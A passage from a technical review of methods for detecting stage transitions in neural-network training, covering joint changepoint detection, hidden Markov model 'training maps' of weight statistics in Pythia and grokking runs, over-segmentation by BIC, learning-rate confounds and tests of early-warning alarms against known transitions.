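Fitting a sloped line to each stage fixes this example, because one stage can then cover the whole drift. Truong and colleagues include these piecewise linear models among their cost functions. The models need two numbers per signal in every stage, which is a lot to estimate when a stage contains only a few checkpoints, and curved drifts can still produce false boundaries.

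Persistent noise, in which a random rise in a signal lasts for many checkpoints, is harder to deal with. If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has correlation φ, and the correlation falls off geometrically with distance, the variance of a long stage's mean grows by a factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 9 for φ = 0.8. A boundary in pure noise then lowers the cost by about 9 per signal instead of 1. With four signals the total is about 36, far above the penalty of 21.8, so the method would find changes almost everywhere.

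*Distributional change point analysis* (2026) compared four methods on recordings of 265 units in a mouse's hippocampus over about 21 minutes. The paper's own method, designed for data with dependence over time, found 50 changes, or one every 25 seconds. The other three found 890, 1,447 and 1,590, or at least one every 1.4 seconds. Nobody knows the true number, but those three methods had found too many changes in simulations with persistent noise.

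One remedy is to subtract from each value the part that the previous value predicts. With φ = 0.8, this means subtracting 80% of the previous value, which lowers the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.6. A sudden jump of 3 then appears as a spike of 5 standard deviations. But if the same rise takes ten checkpoints, the adjusted signal never rises by more than 1.4 standard deviations, so this method can hide the gradual transitions that training often produces. A less drastic option is to leave the signals unadjusted and set the penalty using simulated runs with equally persistent noise. This controls false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

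Changes are also harder to detect in short runs. With only four checkpoints on one side of a boundary, the factor n₁n₂/n stays below 4. To overcome a penalty of 21.8, all four signals would have to jump by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, or one of them alone by 2.3. Saving more checkpoints helps, but less than their number suggests if the noise persists from one checkpoint to the next.

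Unequal sampling can also give one signal too much influence. If the loss has 400 values and the LLC has 40, the same jump of one standard deviation halfway through the run lowers the cost by 100 for the loss and 10 for the LLC. This gives the loss too much weight if its extra values share most of their noise with their neighbours.

### Weights learned from labelled runs

Researchers who know which signals are informative can give them more weight in the joint cost, and even rough weights help a lot if they favour the right signal. In the 14-signal example, equal weights put the change 1.9 standard deviations above chance. Giving the responsive signal a weight of 1 and the others 0.2 raises this to 5.7, compared with 7 for the responsive signal alone. If a flat signal gets the weight of 1 by mistake and the rest get 0.2, the result is 1.1, which is worse than with equal weights.

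The weights can be learned from runs with the true boundaries marked. Truong and colleagues describe a procedure that replaces Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis distance with a matrix learned from labelled series. It repeatedly adjusts the matrix to move the detected boundaries closer to the marked ones. For four signals, the matrix has 10 separate entries, so fitting it to a handful of labelled transitions could easily lead to overfitting. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent examples, so researchers should test the weights on whole runs they did not use for learning.

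Detection settings tuned on one network may not work on another, even with a single signal. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, estimated how many independent directions of movement a series reflects and looked for drops in that number. They applied this to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, in small image classifiers. They froze layers, removed weights or reduced the learning rate at known steps, then chose a detection threshold from these runs. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the same threshold detected every case in which they froze all but the last layer. It did not detect the removed weights or the reduced learning rates within the allowed time.

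*Dynamic Interpretable Change Point Detection for Physiological Data Analysis* (Yu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2023) describes TiVaCPD, a method that weights change scores without using labels. It computes one score for changes in the distribution of the signals and another for changes in the correlations between them. It then combines four versions of these scores, giving more weight to those that differ most from the rest.

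In a simplified version of the method, suppose the four scores at some moment are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first differs from the others by 0.8 on average, and each of the others differs from the remaining three by 0.27 on average. Weighting the scores in proportion to these differences raises the combined score from 0.3, the plain average, to 0.5. This counteracts dilution when the unusual score reflects a real change, but it amplifies the error when the score comes from a faulty measurement, such as an LLC estimate that has exploded. Yu and colleagues adjust the weights further to reduce false alarms. Their method outperformed the alternatives on all their datasets, which included simulations and recordings of human movement.

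The correlation score could be useful for training runs because it can directly detect changes in how signals move together. In the language model discussed earlier, the loss fell and the LLC rose in stage 2, but both fell in stage 3. A detector based on stage means could pick up this change only indirectly, through the signals' levels.

### Language-model studies still use one series at a time

Recent studies of language models have used changepoint algorithms but not joint detection. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of a model to the next. At each checkpoint, he trained probes on every layer, fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy and recorded the curve's steepness. He then ran PELT on the steepness across 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models.

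In the model with 410 million weights, PELT placed a boundary at step 256, where the average steepness rose from 39.6 to 66.0. Rahbar contrasts this with the formation of induction heads at about step 2,000, but that figure comes from earlier research, not from a second signal in the same run. Fitting the steepness and a prefix-matching score together for the same checkpoints would have directly tested which change came first.

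PELT found no boundary in the model with 1.4 billion weights, although the steepness reached about 291 between steps 256 and 1,000 and was near zero by step 4,000. Rahbar attributes the extreme values to poor curve fits. A series like this could overwhelm the others in a joint fit, because one value 200 units too high can add nearly 40,000 to the squared error. Dividing each series by its noise level would help, and so would limiting the influence of any single value.

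In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 classes of grammatical contrast from the BLiMP benchmark. For each class, they tracked the gap between how unlikely the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were under the model. They dated the change in each gap twice, once with a form of CUSUM and once with ruptures, a software package by Truong and colleagues. The dates below are averages over the classes in each group.

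| Preference during training | Classes | CUSUM date (step) | Ruptures date (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from early on | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct later | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong throughout | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The two methods analysed the same data, yet for the second group their average changepoints differ by more than 13,000 steps in a run of 30,800. The gap can be even larger for individual classes. For one class, on causative verbs, CUSUM gave step 30,000 and ruptures gave step 8,200.

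The form of CUSUM is a likely cause. Manna and colleagues used the difference between the means before and after each checkpoint, without the usual scaling for uncertainty. In a series of 50 checkpoints with independent noise, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 noise units in the middle but 0.60 when only three checkpoints lie on one side. The largest difference is therefore more likely to fall near the start or end of the run by chance. Adding more series would not correct this bias, because every series would have it.

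With suitable scaling, a joint analysis of the 67 series could test whether the model's preferences settle at a common time. Summing squared-error costs across the series would count a shift in either direction as evidence of a change. Averaging the gaps would work less well, because the model moves towards the right answer in some classes and the wrong one in others, so the changes would partly cancel.

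## Hidden Markov models fitted to many metrics

Joint detection only divides a run into stages. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can also show whether a stage resembles an earlier one and whether two runs went through the same stages, because it describes every checkpoint of every run with the same small set of states. In three studies, researchers fitted HMMs to hundreds of training runs, each time combining 14 statistics of the network's weights. None of these models included the loss, the LLC, curvature or probe scores.

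### How an HMM assigns states

An HMM has a set of hidden states, a table of probabilities for moving between them and, for each state, a probability distribution over the observed values. The next state depends only on the current one, as *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* explains in describing how neuroscientists apply HMMs to brain recordings. In a Gaussian HMM, each state has a mean for every signal and a covariance matrix, which describes how the signals vary around those means.

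Suppose a model has one signal and two states, A with mean 0 and B with mean 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of staying in the same state is 95% at each checkpoint. A value of 1.8 is about 2.5 times as likely under B as under A. But if the values on either side are close to 0, assigning this checkpoint to B requires two switches, each 19 times less likely than staying, so the model keeps the checkpoint in A and treats the value as noise. If the run instead ends with values of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9, these are together about 120 times as likely under B. That outweighs the factor of 19 for a single switch, so the model assigns the last three checkpoints to B.

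The switching probability therefore has the same effect as the penalty in joint detection. Each switch in this example adds a penalty of 2 log 19, or about 5.9, on the squared-error scale used there.

A changepoint model is a restricted HMM, as Chib showed in 1998. In *Fast estimation of posterior probabilities in change-point models* (2012), for example, the states are numbered and a series can only move to the next one, so it can never return to a state it has left. An ordinary HMM can go from A to B and back to A, which is useful if training collapses and the weights come to resemble an earlier state. A changepoint model would report three unrelated stages. If every run goes through the states once and in the same order, the HMM divides each run into stages as a changepoint model would, but it also matches the stages across runs.

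### From weights to a training map

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, set out the full method:

1. Train the same network with 40 random seeds and save checkpoints.
2. Compute 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint.
3. Standardise each statistic within each run, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Fit Gaussian HMMs with different numbers of states to all the runs together.
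5. Choose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), holding out 20% of the runs for this choice.
6. Draw the states and the moves between them as a diagram, the training map.

Nine of the statistics describe how the weights and biases are distributed. They include the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, and the mean, median and variance of the weights. The other five describe what each layer's weight matrix does to its input, such as the most it can stretch a vector. One of these five is the trace of the weight matrices, not of the Hessian. All 14 are computed from the weights alone, so they need no data and little compute. They also overlap a good deal; Hu and colleagues point out, for instance, that the L2 norm of a matrix is an upper limit on how much it can stretch a vector.

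The fitting procedure, called Baum–Welch, starts with a guess at the states. It calculates the probability that each checkpoint belongs to each state, then uses those probabilities as weights to recalculate the means, covariances and switching probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the initial guess, so trying several is sensible.

More states always allow a closer fit, and BIC charges for them:

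BIC = p log n − 2 log L

Here p is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of checkpoints and L the likelihood of the data under the model. With 14 metrics and unrestricted covariances, each state needs 14 means and 105 covariance entries. Going from five states to six therefore adds 130 parameters, including the new switching probabilities, compared with 13 for a single metric.

Hu and colleagues label each move on the map with the three metrics that most influence the probability of the new state, and with how far the mean of each differs between the two states. They measure influence by calculating how strongly a small change in a metric would affect that probability. The most influential metric can be different from the one whose mean changes most. If two states have the same covariance matrix and the metrics are independent, a metric's influence is proportional to the difference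 in its means divided by its variance. A metric that changes by 0.5 with a variance of 0.05 has five times the influence of one that changes by 2 with a variance of 1. The labels help show how the model tells states apart, but they are not evidence that those metrics caused the change.

### What the maps showed

Hu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiment with 40 seeds. All the runs started in state 1 and reached a low loss in state 3, but by different routes. Of the three routes they describe, the fastest went directly from state 1 to state 3, and the slowest went through states 5 and 2. The L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct move, which is between the drops on the moves from 1 to 2 (0.59) and from 1 to 5 (2.08).

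Memorisation took place entirely inside state 1, so the map has no boundary where the training loss fell almost to zero and the validation loss rose. In a version of the task with more stable training, memorisation again fell inside one state (state 0) and generalisation inside another (state 2). Hu and colleagues define a transition as a period containing a lasting bend in the loss curve, so it makes sense for them to match transitions to states. But anyone using the HMM as a detector needs the boundaries, and in modular addition the HMM fitted to all 14 metrics placed none at memorisation, although the change is obvious in the training loss.

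They also trained networks on sparse parities, where the network has to work out which 3 bits of a 40-bit input matter, and on the image classification benchmarks CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The maps for image classification were straight lines, with every run going through the same states in the same order. Removing two stabilising components from the CIFAR-100 network made its map fork. Runs on the fast branch converged after about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch after about 7,300. Conversely, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made the modular addition network converge about 30 times faster and turned its map into a straight line.

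| Task | States, 14 metrics | States, L2 norm only | Fork in the map | R² for convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | 15 | Yes | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | 5 | No | 0.514 |
| Sparse parities | 6 | 13 | Yes | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 10 | No | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | 15 | Yes | 0.905 |
| MNIST | 6 | 11 | No | 0.049 |

The second and third columns are the closest these studies come to comparing a combination with a single signal. Hu and colleagues prefer the combination because it uses fewer states, which are easier to interpret. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't test accuracy, since neither model had to find a transition at a known time. BIC's penalty for an extra state is also much larger with 14 metrics, which could account for much of the difference in the number of states.

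The maps can show differences that are not visible in the loss. Hu and colleagues fitted an HMM to five public training runs of BERT, an older language model. The average weight at first fell in two runs and rose in the other three, but it ended at about the same value in all five. The HMM put the two groups in different states, although the loss fell at about the same rate in every run. It is unknown whether the difference affected what the models could do.

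### Predicting convergence time is a different task

Hu and colleagues used the share of a run's checkpoints in each state to predict when the run converged, and the R² column shows how well the predictions fit. They counted a run as converged when its validation accuracy first passed a threshold, such as 90% for modular addition. An R² of 0.977 means the shares accounted for nearly all the variation in convergence time between runs.

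Hu and colleagues make clear that this was not a forecast, because the shares come from the complete run, including the part after convergence. If the last state always began exactly at convergence, subtracting its share from the full run would give the convergence time.

R² can be high even when the boundaries are in the wrong place. Suppose three runs converge at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000, and the HMM places their boundaries at 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. Every boundary is 5,000 steps too early, but the regression still gets an R² of 1 because its intercept corrects for the constant difference.

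The low values are just as hard to interpret. If the boundaries follow convergence with a random error of 200 steps, and convergence times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps, R² will be about 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 50 steps, R² will be about 0.06, even though the boundaries are just as accurate. The CIFAR-100 runs were much alike, which left little variation to predict, so the R² of 0.094 on CIFAR-100 is not evidence that the HMM dated changes badly there.

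Hu and colleagues also used the regression to identify "detour" states, which some runs skip and which are associated with later convergence, such as states 2 and 5 in modular addition. A run that generalises late must spend the extra time in some earlier state, so an optional state before generalisation will tend to look like a detour whether or not it slows the network down. The experiments that stabilised and destabilised training are better evidence about causes because they changed the training itself.

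### Fifty language-model runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models. It covers 50 training runs of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues used five states at every size so they could compare the maps, and report that five was close to the best number by BIC throughout.

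In 48 of the 50 runs, the map was a straight line. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, which also had sudden loss spikes and unusually low final accuracy. Both entered state 2 early and never made the normal move to state 3. They jumped to state 4 instead and later returned to state 0, as their accuracy fell sharply.

A changepoint model could have marked these jumps, but it would not have shown the return to state 0. The return may not mean that the weights had become like those of a barely trained network. The HMM must assign every checkpoint to one of its five states, and an unusual checkpoint tends to go to a state with a wide spread. For example, a value of 6 is closer to the mean of a state with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5 than to that of a state with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, but it is about 70 times as likely under the second. An early state could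 easily have a wide spread, because weights change quickly at the start of training.

#### The R² of 0.99

Van der Wal and colleagues also predicted each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. For the largest model, R² was 0.99, but this is based on only ten runs, two of which were the outliers.

The paper lists a value for each seed and calls these values regression coefficients, but they add up to zero across the ten seeds, as predicted accuracy scores would after standardisation. Seed 4 has −2.80 and seed 3 has −0.57, while the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. If these are the predictions, a rule that identified the two outliers and treated the other eight runs as identical would reach an R² of about 0.98. The map is thus good at identifying two failed runs, but this result is almost no evidence of whether it can rank the healthy ones.

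Small samples also inflate R². The five state counts add up to a fixed total, so they give the regression four free predictors. With ten runs, four random predictors would reach an average R² of 0.44. The 70-million-weight model's R² of 0.41 is no better than that.

Van der Wal and colleagues also applied HMMs fitted to four smaller models to the largest model's checkpoints. Three of them did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.96 or 0.97, but the smallest model's HMM reached only 0.18. The states therefore carry over between sizes to some extent, but the regressions all predict the same ten accuracies, so they are not independent confirmations.

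The map also couldn't give much warning, because predictions from part of a run failed until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) were complete. The outliers had left the usual path long before their accuracy dropped, but this was clear only in hindsight.

#### When the states changed

According to the paper's text, the first move between states came at around step 1,000, the next two between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the last at around step 100,000. The paper's table of average dates gives different values.

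| Model size (weights) | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million, without outliers | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the table, both middle moves fall between steps 18,000 and 73,000, well outside the range given in the text. The table is probably right, because the paper elsewhere places these moves in a phase between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The dates for the largest model vary widely even without the two outliers. The date of its first move has a standard deviation of 22,600 steps, which is more than its average.

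#### Standardising across seeds

The description of the standardisation is also puzzling. Hu and colleagues standardised each metric over time within a run, which preserves its trend. Van der Wal and colleagues write that they standardised the statistics across seeds "for each checkpoint". Read literally, this means they subtracted the average of the ten seeds at each checkpoint, which would remove any trend that the seeds share. The HMM would then describe how a run differs from the others at the same step, rather than how far training has progressed.

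The results do not fit that reading well. If all ten runs change state at the same step, every state contains complete sets of ten values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The states would then have the same means and variances, and could differ only in the correlations between metrics. Yet the model with 160 million weights moved from state 0 to state 1 at step 2,000 in every seed. The researchers more likely pooled all the checkpoints of a given model size before standardising, which would preserve the shared trend. This matters for repeating the analysis, because the procedure as literally described would hide the transitions that most runs have in common.

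### Smooth drift cut into states

Like the basic squared-error fit in joint detection, a Gaussian HMM can follow a smooth drift only by splitting it into segments with constant means. BIC often favours the extra states this requires, because the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for adding them.

The approximate BIC values below are for a single metric that rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints, with noise a tenth as large as its overall standard deviation. This metric has no transitions. Lower BIC values are better, and these assume pieces of equal length and omit a constant.

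| States | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | 10 | −93 | −129 | −131 | −111 | −73 |

BIC chooses four states, with boundaries a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the run. More data makes the problem worse. With 40 such runs, extra states improve the fit 40 times as much, while the penalty for them barely rises, and BIC chooses ten. If 14 metrics drift together in 40 runs and the covariances are unrestricted, BIC chooses six.

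Real runs seem to show the same effect. Hu and colleagues describe learning on CIFAR-100 as smooth, and the state changes for both CIFAR-100 and MNIST involve similar, steadily increasing metrics. Selecting by BIC still gave five states for one dataset and six for the other. The exact number depends on the amount of data and how BIC is calculated, so the match with the calculation above is partly luck. Even so, finding five or six states is not evidence of abrupt changes.

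Statisticians know this problem well. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) simulated seven kinds of structure that a basic HMM leaves out, including change over time. Extra states tended to "mop up" the missing structure, so BIC and a similar criterion, AIC, chose too many. BIC works much better when the data do come from an HMM. In one set of simulations in *Are Information criteria good enough* (2023), it correctly chose three states in 96% of series with 500 points, but in only 49% of those with 250. The problem therefore comes more from assuming that the data have distinct states than from BIC itself.

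The spacing of the Pythia boundaries fits this explanation too. In the smallest model, the four states after step 5,000 lasted about 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. Cutting a steady drift into pieces would automatically produce such even spacing, though abrupt changes in a network could also happen to be evenly spaced. The spacing is less regular in the larger models. In the 160-million-weight model, for instance, one state lasted 16,000 steps and the next 43,000.

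If ten runs share a smooth trend, cutting each into five pieces gives similar boundaries in all of them, so consistency between seeds does not show that the boundaries mark distinct stages. A better check is whether the metrics change faster at a boundary than in the middle of a state, which they do not in the straight-line example. Researchers could also simulate smooth curves with the same overall trend and noise as the real metrics, then see whether an HMM puts boundaries at the same steps.

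Another option is to use a model that can represent drift. Hu and colleagues suggest an autoregressive HMM, in which each value also depends on the previous one, so a single state can contain a steady rise. A "sticky" HMM, like the one in *A sticky Poisson Hidden Markov Model for solving the problem of over-segmentation*, makes staying in a state more likely. This prevents rapid switching back and forth, but the model would still have to divide a long drift into levels.

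Even a direct comparison between steps and slopes may be inconclusive. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* compared the two on recordings of dopamine signals. About half of the individual trials fitted a single step best and half fitted a ramp, and the researchers needed other evidence to favour ramps. The study also notes that averaging can turn steps into a ramp if they happen at different times in different trials. Researchers should therefore make this comparison on individual training runs rather than on curves averaged over seeds.

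The HMM itself may also have difficulty detecting real transitions. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* found that it recovered overlapping transitions less well, even when fitted directly to validation accuracy.

### The learning-rate schedule as a shared cause

The Pythia seeds differ in their initial weights and in the composition of their training batches, but all follow the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rises during a warm-up that ends around step 2,000, then falls gradually until the end of training. The schedule can affect all 14 statistics at once, so changes that appear in every statistic and every seed may reflect the schedule rather than something the network has learned.

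In the 160-million-weight model, for example, the first boundary falls at step 2,000 in all ten seeds, just as warm-up ends. Induction heads should also appear at about that time. Olsson and colleagues saw them form between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 onwards, so only the one at step 2,000 falls in that window, and no method could use these checkpoints to separate the end of warm-up from the formation of induction heads.

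Adding a signal from probes would not necessarily help. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and measured the angle between the probes from one checkpoint to the next. A large angle means the network has changed how it represents the information. This shift peaked around step 2,000 and then declined, and they note that it roughly follows the learning rate. The spacing of checkpoints may also contribute. Early checkpoints are only a few steps apart, and the first full gap of 1,000 steps ends at step 2,000, which gives the network more time to change between checkpoints. A detector that combines weight statistics with probes could therefore find a very clear boundary near step 2,000 even if the network gained no new ability.

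The same concern applies to grokking. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) tracked three internal measures in 12 runs on modular arithmetic, and all three changed before accuracy did. The paper warns that such changes "may share a common optimization cause". To show that the structure it measures affects behaviour, it relies on separate experiments that altered trained networks.

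In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders, keeping the schedule fixed. They used a random order and sorted the data in three other ways, by how common the words are, the age at which people usually learn them, and the variety of verbs. They then fitted one HMM to the runs of the 14-million-weight model in all four orders, using the same 14 weight statistics. Among HMMs with 1 to 20 states, the one with five had the best BIC and AIC.

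The runs went through the same sequence of states regardless of how the training data was ordered, and differed only in how long they spent in each state. For example, runs on data sorted by word frequency spent longer in the second phase (P2), while those on data sorted by verb variety or age of learning spent longer in the third (P3). Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data did not create new phases, at least within a five-state model.

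The shared sequence of states is informative because the HMM could have assigned a separate state to one of the data orders. The orders were also very different. Sorting by word frequency, for instance, put much of the computer code near the beginning. But every run used the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser, so the runs would also share a sequence if the states mostly followed the schedule or a smooth drift common to them all.

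The HMM may also have missed a real difference. Late in training, the loss of the small models trained in random order rose, and their output layer came to depend on a few dominant directions. The models trained on sorted data largely avoided this dependence, yet the shared map has no separate state for it, possibly because the 14 statistics summarise the whole network. A change in one layer can be lost among the others, much as flat signals hide a change in joint detection.

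The opposite experiment would better show what causes the boundaries. Researchers could keep the data order and initial weights fixed, then end warm-up at step 4,000 in some runs and step 2,000 in others, saving checkpoints every 100 steps around both points. If the first boundary moved with the end of warm-up while the prefix-matching score still rose at its original time, the boundary would be due to the schedule. If both moved, researchers would also need to intervene on the induction heads to tell which change the HMM had detected.

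## Tests against transitions whose timing is known

Researchers can tell whether a boundary is in the right place only if they know when the network changed. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* compares 53 measures on ordinary modular addition and on the multilingual version described earlier. All 53 come from the network's weights, internal representations or outputs, so researchers can compute them without knowing how the network solves the task. The paper fits Gaussian HMMs to the measures' trajectories and assesses how well the models recover the training phases.

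The LLC, prediction entropy and PCA effective dimension were most consistently among the best measures. Prediction entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers. PCA effective dimension is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The LLC depends on the loss at nearby weights, while prediction entropy depends only on the outputs, so the two may well make different errors, which would make them good candidates to combine. But a ranking of individual measures can't show whether a combination would beat the best of them.

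Recovery got worse for all 53 measures once the transitions overlapped, even when the researchers fitted the HMM to validation accuracy. Validation accuracy measures learning directly, so part of the problem is probably the HMM, as the paper acknowledges. Adding more signals to the same kind of model may therefore not solve it.

### Why overlap is difficult

*Developmental Stages in Multi-Problem Grokking*, a course project write-up, shows the same difficulty with the LLC. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition and multiplication at once, with addition making up 30% to 70% of the training problems. When the mix was uneven, the network generalised on the more common operation much earlier, but the LLC showed a single decline in every run. That decline began earlier when the mix was more uneven, so the LLC responded to the first operation but did not separate the two.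 The runs had large loss spikes, and the curves were smoothed with a rolling average, which could have merged two nearby declines.

Two changes can merge even without noise. Suppose the rate of each change follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 500 steps, and a signal is the sum of two equal changes. The signal has two points of steepest change only if the midpoints of the changes are more than 1,000 steps apart. If they are closer, it has one, halfway between them. Other signals that add the changes in the same way also have only one, so combining them does not recover the second boundary.

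A signal that responds to only one of the changes helps. In the course project, separate test losses for addition and multiplication showed the two events clearly. When transitions overlap, having signals that respond differently to each change is therefore more important than having many signals.

HMMs can also miss the short state between two overlapping transitions. In the earlier HMM example, each switch added a penalty of about 5.9. If each transition moves a single signal by one standard deviation of its noise, the middle state has to last about six checkpoints before the better fit outweighs the penalty for an extra switch. Combining four signals that all move by that much, with independent noise, reduces this to two checkpoints.

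### One successful alarm out of 63

Several studies test whether a signal can predict grokking before test accuracy rises. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a one-hidden-layer network on addition modulo 97. They used 15 seeds, plus five control runs with random labels, which a network can memorise but cannot generalise from. They dated grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%.

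The alarm went off when a signal rose a set number of standard deviations above its average in a baseline window at the start of training. Of the 63 combinations of signal, window and threshold tested, only one gave an early alarm in every grokking run and no false alarms in the controls. It used the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient), a window of 5,000 steps and a threshold of three standard deviations. The same signal and threshold did much worse with other windows.

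| Baseline window (steps) | Early alarms in grokking runs | False alarms in controls | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory because they tried so many combinations. They also had only five control runs. Even if they had tested only one combination, zero false alarms in five runs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

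An alarm set to go off at step 10,000 in every run would have given much the same warning as the gradient norm. The networks grokked at step 12,633 on average, with a standard deviation of only 297 steps, so the fixed alarm would have gone off before grokking in all 15. It would also have gone off in every control, so the five control runs provide the only evidence that the gradient norm is better than a fixed alarm.

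The choice of baseline window can also create a lead by itself. Another signal, the Fourier inverse participation ratio, measures how periodic the network's weights are. It crossed the threshold at the first check after the baseline window in nearly every run, whichever window the researchers chose. Its lead was therefore 10,000 steps with the shortest window and 2,500 with the longest. It also crossed the threshold in all five controls.

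A signal that changes too late to give a warning can still date a transition well. Mehendale and Chopra also trained one-layer transformers and tracked effective rank, here roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. In the first set of runs, effective rank fell most steeply an average of 964 steps after grokking. They then trained 15 new seeds, and the lag averaged 850 steps with a standard deviation of 524. Subtracting 964 steps from the time of the steepest fall in each new run would date grokking with a typical error of about 540 steps, which is small given that those networks grokked anywhere between steps 7,000 and 17,750.

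This is a demanding standard for a combined detector, and it comes from a single signal tested on new seeds. But the correction applies only to that kind of network. In the network with one hidden layer, the steepest fall came about 9,700 steps after grokking.

### How picking the best signal afterwards inflates its score

*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* used a generator that builds each image from three known factors. At every checkpoint, probes measured how well those factors could be read from the network's internal features. In many runs this score rose and then fell abruptly, and the study used the fall to date the decline. These known dates make the study a useful test of detectors, although the decline is a loss of learned information rather than a new stage of learning.

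The best pairings of signal and changepoint method gave a timely alarm for only 9 of the 26 declines described in the discussion of voting. Three signals reached that figure, with different numbers of false alarms.

| Signal | Timely alarms (of 26 declines) | False alarms (of 13 runs without a decline) |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, a part of the training loss that keeps outputs close to a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |
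| α-ReQ, which measures how unevenly the features vary across directions | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of intrinsic dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |

The training loss gave at most four timely alarms. The study set its thresholds on separate control runs, which is good practice, but those runs used a different distribution of images. It also designed a second way of setting thresholds after seeing the results of the first.

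The study ran three changepoint methods on 27 signals with two ways of setting thresholds, for a total of 162 pairings. Picking the best of so many inflates its score. Suppose no pairing is informative and each has a 10% chance of a timely alarm for any given decline, roughly what a randomly timed alarm would achieve. An average pairing would then catch 2.6 of the 26 declines, but if the pairings were independent, the best would catch at least seven about 85% of the time. Real pairings resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but the best one would still probably do worse on new runs.

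This makes the best signal picked afterwards an unfairly strong baseline. In the example, a combined detector fixed in advance could catch six declines, more than twice the average, and still catch fewer than a signal that contains no information. If researchers try many ways of combining the signals and report only the best, the bias favours the combination instead.

### A fixed alarm tested on new seeds

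One way to avoid this bias is to set the alarm's rule before testing it on new runs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) did this in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* for small transformers learning modular addition. At each step, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct answer on 100 training examples. They summarised the spread of these probabilities with 19 numbers and fitted a linear model to how those numbers changed within a short window. The signal is the residual, the share of the change that the linear model does not reproduce.

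Their alarm went off when the residual exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. They chose this rule as a rough guide and did not tune it on the test runs. Of the 17 runs with new seeds, five grokked and 12 did not. The table includes two other rules for comparison.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times the baseline once | 5 | 11 |
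| Above 10 times the baseline twice in a row | 4 | 6 |
| Above 20 times the baseline once | 2 | 3 |

In the four grokking runs that the rule detected, the alarm came a median of 1,068 steps before grokking. But there were only five grokking runs, so the 80% detection rate is compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%. On an older set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs and raised no false alarms. A threshold can therefore behave very differently on two sets of seeds, even for the same task.

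Wang and colleagues also compared the residual with the total weight norm, and which signal did better depended on the scoring method. They first ranked 22 runs by each signal's highest value and computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run ranks above a randomly chosen run that does not grok. The norm had an AUROC of 0.98 and the residual 0.41, which is worse than guessing. They then set both thresholds to give a 50% false-alarm rate on the older seeds and applied them to the new ones. The residual caught 75% of the grokking runs, while the norm triggered no alarms.

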